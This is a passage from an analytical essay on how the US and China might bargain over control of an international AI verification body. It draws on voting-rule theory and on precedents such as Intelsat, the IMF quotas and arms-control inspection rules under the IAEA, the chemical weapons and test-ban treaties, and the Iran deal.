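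Insulation is also less reliable than the model assumes. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, notes that governments often abolish or restructure agencies. De Figueiredo says his results would be similar if the protection were temporary, though a weak group would presumably give up less to get it.

The discussion so far assumes that the weaker group can insulate its programme without anyone else's consent. In a treaty, or when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, it needs its rival's consent, which the rival has good reason to refuse. In the example above, the group that governs nine years in ten gets 0.90 a year if it can overturn the weaker group's programme and only 0.54 if it can't. A party therefore values political insurance most when its opponent is most likely to reject it. The weaker party can still get this insurance by offering something in return, or by using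 a veto it holds now and may soon lose.

### Which shifts help and which hurt

The veil argument is about whether both sides would want a deal, while the commitment problem is about whether the deal would last. An example using Powell's numbers shows how uncertainty about future power can also ease the commitment problem. Suppose everyone knows that the rising side's guarantee will go from 3 to 7 next year and stay there. The shift is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3, which exceeds the surplus of 1, so the deal fails. Now suppose the guarantee is equally likely to go to 7 or to 1. When the future is uncertain, Powell's condition uses the average, which is 4. The shift is then 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, which is less than the surplus, so a deal can hold even though power will move a long way in one direction or the other.

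Uncertainty about the direction of a shift therefore makes a deal easier, while a large, fast shift in a known direction makes one harder. If the shift is small or slow enough, the sides may still reach a lopsided agreement even when they know its direction, as they could at long odds in Forethought's model. Uncertainty doesn't help much if today's position is a fluke. For example, a party that usually loses but has just won an election cannot be sure of losing the next one, but the expected shift against it is still large.

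The theories also make different predictions about who will resist an agreement and whether a sunset clause would help.

| Theory | Agreement is hardest when | Who resists | Effect of a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil of uncertainty | The parties can tell whom the rules will favour. | The side that expects to gain control resists limits on it. | It hurts, because people can predict the near future more easily. |
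| Holding out | A rule that clearly favours one side will last a long time. | Both sides do, and each wants the body on its own terms. | It helps, because winning is worth less. |
| Commitment problem | Power will shift far and fast in a known direction. | The declining side does, even if the terms look generous. | It helps little, because the stronger side can demand more at renewal. |
| Insulation | A usually weak party holds power but needs its rival's consent. | The side that expects to govern later resists protections. | It hurts, because the weaker side's protection runs out. |

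If a declining side rejects generous terms but accepts them once the rules are harder to change, it probably fears that the other side won't keep its commitments. If two sides agree on what to inspect but argue for years over who will chair the body, they are more likely to be holding out for better terms. De Figueiredo's argument would be weakened if parties that regularly alternate in power still refused to protect each other's programmes, unless cooperation was worth very little to them.

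The record of past negotiations will overrepresent disputes over terms. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they cannot enforce. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Researchers who study serious negotiations therefore mostly see cases in which enforcement already looked possible. Drezner (2000) found an exception in joint economic sanctions, which fail because of problems with enforcement rather than bargaining. If Harack and colleagues are right that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, the United States and China might hold only vague talks even if neither cared who ran the verification body.

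## Which rules decide who controls a body, and what happens to them when power moves?

Negotiators who expect power to shift can write rules that resist the shift or rules that follow it. If they do neither, a body can reflect its founding balance of power for decades. Japan and Germany play modest roles in the United Nations because they have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision to deny them permanent seats on the Security Council. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), give this as an example of why states fight so hard over the design of institutions.

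The table compares the main rules from the point of view of a side whose power is changing.

| Rule | Whom it protects | How it fails | What a rising side wants | What a declining side wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Whoever fills the seats | The appointer picks loyalists or leaves seats empty. | Many vacancies after its rise | Long terms that start now |
| Limits on removal | Sitting members and the side that chose them | The government finds a pretext or cuts their budget. | Removal at will | Removal only for proven misconduct |
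| Staggered terms | The side that made the earlier appointments | Early resignations speed up the change. | Short terms | Long terms |
| Party-balance limit | The side out of power | "Independents" vote with the majority. | No limit | A right to choose its own members |
| Simple majority | Whoever can assemble half the votes | The majority exploits the rest, who may leave. | This rule, once it expects to hold half | This rule for minor matters only |
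| Supermajority | Any minority large enough to block | Little passes. | A threshold it will be able to reach | A threshold it will still be able to block |
| Named veto | The country that holds it | The holder blocks action against itself. | No veto for its rival | A veto that doesn't depend on its size |
| Weighted votes | The largest contributors | The weights go out of date. | Frequent, automatic updates | Fixed weights |
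| Funding | Whoever pays | The payer withholds the money. | Yearly budgets | Money paid in advance |
| Sunset or review clause | The side that will be stronger on the date | Both sides race for position beforehand. | Expiry unless everyone renews | Continuation unless everyone agrees to a change |
| Amendment | Everyone whom the other rules protect | The rules become obsolete, or members go around them. | A low threshold | A high threshold |

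A side that expects to gain power is weak today, so it may want these protections now but want them removed once it has risen. A declining side will need the protections later, but they help its rival now. When a rule starts or ends can therefore matter as much as its content.

### Replacing the members of a board

Suppose a new government gains the power to fill seats on a five-member board. Its opponents hold every seat, and one seat falls vacant each year. If members serve out their terms, the government gets its first seat in year one and a majority in year three. If it can remove members at will, it can replace all five on its first day.

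A party-balance limit caps the seats that one party may hold. If the cap is three of five seats, the new government's party already holds the other two when it takes office. It gains a majority the first time an opponent's seat falls vacant. That could happen in year one, or as late as year three if its own two members' terms end first.

| Rules | Seats on day one | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | After year 5 |
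|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal at will | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staggered terms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Staggered terms and a cap of three, earliest change | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staggered terms and a cap of three, latest change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The cap keeps the new majority narrow, but it can also bring that majority sooner. It suits a party that mainly worries about having nobody on the board, because two members can read the documents and warn outsiders about what the majority is doing, even though they cannot win a vote. However, the cap applies only to party labels, so a government can fill the remaining seats with independents who agree with it. Letting each party choose its own members would prevent this, although the board might then consist entirely of partisans.

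Staggered terms only delay a change of control. If two parties alternate in office every four years, each gains a majority on the board in its third year and keeps it until its rival's third year. A party that loses an election therefore keeps its majority for about two more years. This delay helps a party get through one bad election, but it does little for a country that expects to fall behind in AI permanently.

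The new government may also have ways around the terms. If it can change the size of the board, it can add six seats, fill them and outvote the original five immediately. It can also stop the board from working by leaving vacancies open. A board that needs three members present could not act after the third vacancy. To prevent both tactics, negotiators could fix the number of seats and let members stay until their successors arrive. In the United States, protection from removal also depends on what the courts allow.

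### Raising the number of votes

Raising the voting threshold makes decisions slower, but it means fewer states can be outvoted. Posner and Sykes see this trade-off in voting among states, as Buchanan and Tullock did for individuals choosing a constitution. According to Forethought's rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), Posner and Sykes expect states to choose lower thresholds when they have similar interests or care more about the future. The United States and China have very different interests, so on this theory they should want a high threshold.

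Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory. They blame the great powers less than the difficulty of designing a system that both decides efficiently and protects its members. They suggest quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs a member more than the last, so that members spend heavily only on what matters most to them. They admit it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

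A shift in power changes who can block a decision under a given voting threshold. If a decision needs T per cent of the votes, any side with more than 100 − T per cent can block it. Suppose country A has 60 per cent today, country B has 20, and a group of smaller countries that vote together has the other 20. In five years, A and B will have 40 each.

| Votes needed | Today | In five years |
|---|---|---|
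| More than half | A decides alone. | Any two of the three can decide. |
| Two-thirds | Only A can block alone. | A and B can each block. |
| 85 per cent | Each of the three can block. | Each of the three can still block. |

A declining side should therefore choose the threshold based on the smallest share it expects to hold. If A fears that it will eventually fall to 16 per cent, it needs a threshold above 84 per cent to keep its veto. B may also like a threshold of 85 per cent, because it gets a veto while it is still weak. A high threshold could thus be the easiest for both to accept, even though the body would seldom decide anything.

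Koremenos and colleagues, who assume that states fear bad surprises, similarly conjecture that states will want more individual power to block decisions when they are less sure how the world will turn out. This complicates the argument that a veil of uncertainty leads to fair rules. Giving every state a veto is fair, and cautious governments may want that behind a veil, but it could leave inspectors without permission to inspect. How much harm a deadlock does depends on whether the body has a green-light or a red-light rule.

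The same work conjectures that each member's control will fall as membership grows. Giving every member of a large organisation a veto would paralyse it, so states give up their own veto in return for an end to everyone else's. The European Union moved towards majority voting as it expanded. A verification body with only two leading members would put much less pressure on either to give up its veto.

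International bodies often require unanimity. According to Forethought's survey, roughly 45 per cent of organisations in the post-war period have used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. The survey also cites work by Blake and Payton on about 300 organisations, which found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* offers an explanation. It models countries that nobody can force to obey a vote, and finds that unanimity is the best system in a wide range of such cases. A majority could vote to inspect a Chinese or American data centre, but the host government would still have to let the inspectors in.

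Formal votes are also becoming less common. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus decision-making. Formal rules still matter, because members who know they would lose a vote have less reason to hold out. However, Forethought reports a survey in which people working at international organisations thought that consensus rules made organisations worse at solving problems.

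### Weights and money

Powerful states often ask for more votes than other states get. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that control will be more unequal when members' contributions are more unequal, because the largest contributors know the organisation needs them. The founders of the United Nations gave the permanent members of the Security Council vetoes partly because they thought the Council could not enforce its resolutions without those countries' soldiers and money.

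The European Payments Union, which helped European countries trade with one another after the Second World War, shows how negotiators can limit such an advantage. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reports that the United States supplied the hard currency, wanted strong control over European economic policy, and got a managing board that decided by majority. In return, European governments got limits on the board's authority, and each could veto the board's decisions in a separate organisation. An AI verification body could similarly let a small board order routine inspections by majority and leave the most intrusive ones to a council whose members have vetoes.

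Weighted voting requires choosing what to measure. A country whose AI industry is growing will want the body to count current computing power and update the figures every year. A country that leads today will prefer a fixed schedule of weights, or a measure that changes slowly, such as total contributions since the founding. If votes depended on declared chips, countries would have a small incentive not to hide chips, because doing so would lose them votes. But the countries with the most to inspect would then have the most power over inspections.

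The United States and China have both accepted unequal votes in ITER, an international project to develop fusion energy. According to Forethought, the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10. But the members must agree unanimously to choose the director-general, set the budget or amend the agreement, so neither country has had to accept weighted voting on the most important decisions.

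A large contributor that lacks the votes to get its way can also threaten to withhold money. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) argues that an organisation's formal decisions cannot depart too far from the underlying balance of power, since powerful states may otherwise participate less or work behind the scenes to undo them. It mentions the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, in which the US Congress threatened to cut American payments to the United Nations unless large contributors gained more say over the budget. A declining country that fears such pressure from its rival could insist that members pay several years' costs in advance. The rising country would presumably prefer to approve funding one year at a time.

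### Deciding when to reopen the bargain

Flexible rules can make an agreement less frightening to join. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member deal with a special problem without changing the agreement, as when a trade treaty allows temporary protection against a surge of imports. Transformative flexibility lets the members change the agreement through a review or a sunset clause.

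"The Rational Design of International Institutions" (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) conjectures that states will want more flexibility when they are less certain about the future and when they disagree more sharply over how to divide the gains. It also conjectures that agreements with many members will be less flexible, because renegotiating with forty countries takes longer than with seven. An AI agreement between a few leading countries should therefore include plenty of opportunities for review.

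Lutz-Alexander Busch and Barbara Koremenos also offer a partial answer to Fearon's worry that long agreements cause long quarrels over terms. They show that, under certain conditions, a series of shorter agreements can leave less at stake in each negotiation and still deter cheating, because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. But a review helps only if the parties can learn from the years before it. Koremenos finds that renegotiation becomes less attractive when an agreement's effects are hard to separate from those of other events. If inspectors visited B's data centres twice as often as A's, the parties might disagree about whether the inspectors were biased or B's sites were more suspicious.

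A veto can be set to expire. For the Antarctic Treaty's first thirty years, its members could change it only by unanimous consent. After that, any member could press for renegotiation under majority rule. States could therefore join knowing that the others could not outvote them for three decades. Negotiators of an AI agreement could choose a much shorter period, such as five years, but a country that expected to be in the minority by then would have little reason to accept it.

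The rule for what happens if the parties fail to agree at a review matters at least as much as the review's date. If the body closes unless everyone renews it, the side that needs it less gains bargaining power. If the existing terms continue, the side they favour can wait. A country that leads today but expects to decline will usually want the existing terms to continue, unless it thinks it could manage without inspections more easily than its rival.

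Weak states may also want the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans describe exit clauses as insurance against later changes in policy. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, they found these clauses more often in those that used majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. An exit clause is riskier in a verification body, because a country could leave just before inspectors found a violation. A long notice period, with inspections continuing until it ends, would reduce this risk.

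Members can use the amendment rule to change all the other rules, so organisations often set a high threshold for it, such as two-thirds in the World Health Organization and 85 per cent in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A high threshold can push members to negotiate in a different organisation instead. Koremenos and colleagues note that the countries producing most patents moved negotiations over intellectual property to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement than the UN agency already responsible for the subject.

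The evidence for these conjectures is much stronger on flexibility than on control. In *Rational Design*, all five case studies that examined the link between uncertainty and flexibility supported it, and three of four supported the link between disagreements over dividing the gains and flexibility. There were only four findings on control. Two supported the link between uncertainty and the power to block, one gave qualified support to the link between contributions and control, and one contradicted the conjecture that individual control falls as membership grows. In that last case, states kept their vetoes over international aviation despite their large number because they associated aviation with sovereignty and security. They may well see AI the same way, in which case a small founding group's vetoes could survive as others join.

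Koremenos and colleagues concede that their framework needs a fuller account of power. They mostly explain which design helps states solve a shared problem, and pay less attention to how states bargain over that design. Their theory can give reasons to expect that a US–China body would have vetoes and regular reviews, but it offers little basis for predicting which country would get the better terms.

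### Intelsat: giving up a majority

The United States accepted a planned loss of control over Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In the early 1960s, it had the technology to build a system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to involve other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in the developing world. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology wasn't good enough, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

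The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the 1964 treaty, which gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. These shares were based on estimates of telephone traffic that included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including those calls favoured the United States because of places such as Hawaii. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

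Members that joined later could together hold no more than 17 per cent, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent at first and at least 50.5 per cent after this dilution. These figures don't quite fit, since reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9, but either way the United States would keep about half the votes.

The United States still could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellites, needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. As the largest member, the United States could block any of these decisions, but it needed some European support to pass them. For some urgent matters, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan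 together held exactly 8.5 per cent of the votes, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them.

The United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms by accepting that members would renegotiate them later. The treaty required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and required the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. They agreed in advance that these terms had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. As its power declined, the United States therefore had its partners' promise to protect its investment, and they knew they would get a larger say.

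The talks began in February 1969, and members agreed on a text in May 1971. The Intelsat (1971) agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The interim terms applied until then, so the United States kept its advantage throughout the delay. This gave it a reason to bargain slowly, though the dates alone don't show that it did so on purpose.

The final Intelsat agreement tied votes to members' use of the system but capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used it. Comsat lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. Each country had one vote in an assembly that sat alongside bodies with weighted votes. The members also made it easier to set up regional systems outside Intelsat, which the United States had opposed.

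Intelsat is evidence that a leading country will sometimes accept a decline in control that it can foresee. The United States expected less favourable terms in 1973 than in 1964, but it signed both agreements. It needed willing partners because a global system required ground stations in other countries, and most of its partners were allies. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat in proposing a joint project to build AI that matches the best humans at almost all economically useful thinking. The precedent fits a project among allies better than a body through which rivals would inspect each other.

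### The IMF: keeping a veto

The IMF lends to countries in economic distress and gives most of its votes according to each member's quota, which also determines how much the member pays in. A formula estimates what the quotas should be:

(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, while variability measures how much the payments it receives and its capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly favours small countries, because a country whose figure inside the brackets is ten times another's has a calculated quota only about nine times as large.

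The formula only guides negotiations. Changing the actual quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so the other members cannot change them without it. Forethought notes that no other country can block such a change alone. The United States has protected this position before. Amending the IMF's founding treaty originally took 80 per cent of the votes. In 1978, when the American share had fallen to about a fifth, the members raised the threshold to 85 per cent, which let the United States keep its veto with a smaller share.

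In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved more than 6 per cent of quotas to large emerging economies and other underrepresented countries. China's share of the votes would rise from about 4 to about 6 per cent, while the United States would keep its veto. The American government had supported the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. A domestic dispute caused the delay, even though the reform barely affected American control. Any AI agreement that needs Congress's consent could be delayed in the same way.

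In December 2023 the governors approved the next increase, which raised every member's quota by 50 per cent and so left their relative shares unchanged. Even this increase needed the consent of members with 85 per cent of the votes, and it missed its first deadline in November 2024. The governors left any realignment to the next review, due by December 2028. China still has about 6 per cent of the votes, although it produces roughly a sixth of the world's output.

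Regular reviews are not enough to make votes follow power, since the IMF must review its quotas at least every five years and its votes still lag. Intelsat's members had also agreed in advance on some of what a new deal must contain, and the United States needed their cooperation to run the system. In the IMF, the existing quotas stay in place if a review fails, and the country with the veto finds them acceptable. Negotiators who want an AI body's votes to follow power would do better to have the weights update automatically and require a large majority to stop the update. A country that expects to decline would realize it was going to lose votes and ask for something in return.

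Blocking reform has risks for the declining side too, because the rising side may support a rival body. China belongs to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 with votes weighted by contributions and without the United States as a member. Countries can borrow from two development banks without much difficulty, but if the United States and China each supported a separate verification body, the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre. Neither government would then have much reason to accept the conclusion of the body the other supported.

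## How have arms control treaties settled who can order an inspection?

Since 1946, arms control negotiators have argued about who may send inspectors to a site whose owner objects. Their proposals have ranged from an authority that no country could overrule to a vote requiring a majority of a council's members.

| Agreement | Who can start an inspection of a suspicious site | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
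| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | An international authority | No single country, under the American proposal |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1956 | The agency's director-general, who has to ask the host country | The host country's refusal |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Any member | Three-quarters of the council voting against it |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 (not in force) | Any member that wins 30 of 51 council votes | 22 council members withholding their votes |
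| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The IAEA, backed by five of eight commission members | Four commission members withholding their votes |

### The Baruch Plan: who gives up what first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and both superpowers expected that to change. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build one ranged from a few years to twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

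In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could be used to make bombs, and license and inspect the rest. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, so that countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out the controls.

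Each proposal put most of the risk on the other side, so both sides faced a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would have both its weapons and a good map of Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its lead at once in return for controls that nobody had yet designed and that a Soviet veto could make useless.

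The dispute over the veto was more plainly about control. Most UN members sided with the United States in 1946, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes without its veto. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan, which would have restricted the veto, then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still block it.

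It is hard to learn much from this failure, because control-seeking, fear of exposure and the commitment problem all predict a Soviet refusal. Stalin also badly wanted his own bomb, and a different voting rule would probably not have changed his mind.

### The IAEA: seats for the most advanced

The governments that wrote the IAEA's Statute ten years later aimed lower. They left existing weapons alone and created an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to military use. They expected the technology to spread but couldn't be sure which countries would become good at it.

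The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Statute reserves seats on the Board of Governors for the members most advanced in atomic technology, without naming them. Each year the outgoing Board picks those members, and then the most advanced member in any region that still has no such seat. The original Statute reserved five seats for the most advanced members worldwide. Amendments raised that to nine and then, after China joined in 1984, to ten. India has sat on the Board from the beginning, although it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections.

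The other countries gave the leaders near-permanent seats and in return got a Board that the leaders could not run alone. The membership elects 22 of today's 35 governors. Each governor has one vote, so a rising country gains a seat and a single vote. According to Forethought, the agency normally decides by simple majority but needs two-thirds of the Board to set the budget or choose the director-general.

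The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", so the countries already on the Board judge who qualifies. Even so, Board seats have followed capability better than IMF quotas have followed economic output, partly because members could add a seat for China without taking one from another country. Members have found it harder to agree on other enlargements. In 1999 they adopted an amendment to expand the Board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few of them had ratified it.

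A seat on the Board is of limited use when a country refuses to admit inspectors. IAEA staff arrange routine visits to the sites a country has declared. For access to other sites under a standard agreement, the director-general has to request a special inspection, and the country has to agree. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea, after its tests suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A special inspection in Romania in 1992 had gone smoothly, but a new government had invited the inspectors to examine its predecessor's work.

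### Chemical weapons: an inspection that is hard to stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory.

The idea owes a lot to an American proposal that the United States later regretted. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty with short-notice inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the later test ban talks, some observers think the United States wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union and never expected it to accept. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev indicated that he would accept it. American defence and intelligence agencies and chemical companies then looked more closely at what foreign inspectors might see, and in July 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker process. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously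 approved. Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed the change, while Australia, Japan and Britain supported their ally despite objections from their own experts.

The Gulf War helped settle the argument, because inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from the IAEA and most governments concluded that a new body would need wide powers. Australia proposed a compromise that kept short-notice inspections but added British proposals for "managed access", which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The compromise also included measures to discourage malicious requests, and the United States accepted it.

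Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains the resulting red-light rule. A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. Within 12 hours of receiving it, the Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision, and the Council's discussions cannot delay the inspectors. The accused must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry.

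The Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on it, only the other 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them refuse to stop it. Even a fairly isolated country can therefore get its inspection. In exchange, the host has a good deal of influence over what the inspectors see. It may protect sensitive installations and offer alternatives to full access, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. If the Council later finds that the accuser abused its right, it can consider making that country pay some of the costs.

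The Soviet Union broke up before the talks ended, and few governments could have known who would be accusing whom twenty years later. The veil of uncertainty would predict equal rights for every member. But the United States knew that it had more military and commercial secrets than most, and it bargained accordingly.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first twenty-five years, no member requested a challenge inspection, though several accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused member can say they cleared it. It might also retaliate with a request of its own. Members have preferred other methods. In 2018, after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, they voted 82 to 24, despite Russian objections, to let the convention's staff identify those responsible.

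Supporters of short-notice inspections hoped they would deter cheating, and Johnson compares them to random drug tests for athletes. But athletes know that testers sometimes turn up, while the power to order these inspections has gone unused. It might still have deterred some governments, but it evidently didn't deter Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

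### Nuclear tests: an inspection that is hard to start

Many of the same diplomats later negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, and some hoped to reopen the bargain over chemical weapons. The United States again wanted quick inspections that were easy to approve. One reason was that aftershocks and some radioactive gases fade soon after an underground explosion. France and Britain also wanted speed but were more willing to compromise. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections only as a last resort, after compulsory consultations. Johnson reports that China feared espionage and interference, while Israel mainly worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its sensitive sites.

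The negotiators argued for a long time over whether to adopt a red-light or a green-light rule, and some who wanted a green light sought a two-thirds majority. They compromised on a green-light rule with a threshold of 30 votes, halfway between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34) of the 51-member council. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's verification rules, credits this compromise with allowing the negotiators to conclude the treaty.

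If 25 members support an inspection, 15 oppose it and 11 abstain, the inspection doesn't happen under the test ban treaty. It would go ahead under a three-quarters red-light rule like the one for chemical weapons, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it.

The default changes once inspectors are on the ground, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban.

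| Decision | What happens if the Council doesn't act | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection (within 96 hours of the request) | No inspection | 30 to approve |
| Continue after the first progress report (due within 25 days) | It continues | 26 to stop it |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 to approve |
| Extend the inspection by up to 70 days | It ends after 60 days | 26 to approve |
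| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | It ends | 34 to keep it going |

To address some countries' fear of intrusion, the treaty made inspections hard to start and required separate votes on the most intrusive steps. It also made inspections hard for opponents to cut short, because other countries feared obstruction. The Council can punish abusive requests by suspending a country's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

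Control over inspections depended on evidence as well as votes, because a country needs evidence to request one. The United States had the best satellites and sensors, and nobody expected it to lose that lead soon. Some states argued that requests should not rest on national intelligence, since the countries with the most of it would use it selectively. The United States insisted that such intelligence be allowed, and the treaty lets a country base its request on national intelligence, the treaty's own monitoring network, or both. China had proposed adding internationally funded satellites to that network, which would have made other countries less dependent on American evidence, but most delegations thought them too expensive.

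The negotiators had a similar dispute over the treaty's data centre. The United States wanted the centre to process data and pass it on, leaving the analysis to governments. Few governments could do that analysis in time, so the American plan would in practice have shut most members out of decisions. Germany was the first Western ally to oppose it publicly. In May 1996 the United States accepted a centre that would filter the data using agreed criteria and give members some technical help. The centre is still not allowed to conclude that a country has broken the treaty.

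The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's inspection rule is untested because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can block it. The Arms Control Association lists nine whose ratifications are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The list includes all four of the countries that most wanted to restrict inspections, but also the country that pushed hardest to make them easy, so the voting rule can't fully explain the missing ratifications. The treaty's monitoring network already works, and it can detect an explosion without a vote. In 2006, when the network was about 60 per cent complete, twenty of its stations detected North Korea's first test.

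### Iran: turning the veto around

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The six powers knew roughly how power would shift, because the main limits on enriching uranium would lapse after ten to fifteen years. Western governments also expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to restore UN sanctions.

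Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a disputed inspection of a suspicious site that Iran had not declared needed a vote in favour. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the seven countries in the deal and the European Union had another seven days to decide what Iran should do. A decision needed five of the eight votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China had only three votes between them, so they could not block the other five. After President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had four votes and would have needed Russian or Chinese support. There is no public record of the commission ever voting to order an inspection.

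The better-known innovation was "snapback", which let a single participant bring back UN sanctions on Iran. A participant that believed another was seriously failing to keep the deal could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions returned. Russia and China kept their vetoes but could not use them to protect Iran, because a veto could only stop the relief from continuing. In exchange, Iran got a time limit on snapback, which would expire in October 2025.

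The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States had already left the deal, and other governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. France, Germany and Britain had a stronger claim when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the provision expired. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

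The procedure therefore overcame the veto as intended, but it did not get inspectors back into Iran. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and the IAEA had since been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium. After snapback, Iran declared that a recent arrangement for resuming inspections no longer applied, and Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The end date had also put pressure on the Europeans, who would permanently lose the power to restore sanctions if they neither used it in time nor extended it. They had offered an extension if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks.

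### Answering an accusation

Inspected countries need a way to challenge what inspectors report. The test ban treaty gives them 48 hours to comment on a draft report, and the chemical weapons treaty lets them take part when the Council reviews the findings.

In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's arms control database for access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the weight of reporting and compliance). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two countries tended to combine strong inspection powers with heavy reporting and compliance duties. Those with many members tended to offer more consultation but weaker inspections.

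The finding is plausible but weakly supported. The team's forum post summarising it doesn't report scores for individual agreements or the size of the gap. Part of the link between access and burden may come from the definitions, since a duty to admit inspectors gives one side access and the other a burden. The coding also records whether a mechanism exists but not whom it affects. The team acknowledges this problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose mechanisms look mild on paper even though the burden of inspection falls on countries without nuclear weapons. A count of formal rights also leaves out actions such as North Korea's in 1993, when it contested the IAEA's suspicions by keeping inspectors out.

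### Are secrets a bigger obstacle than control?

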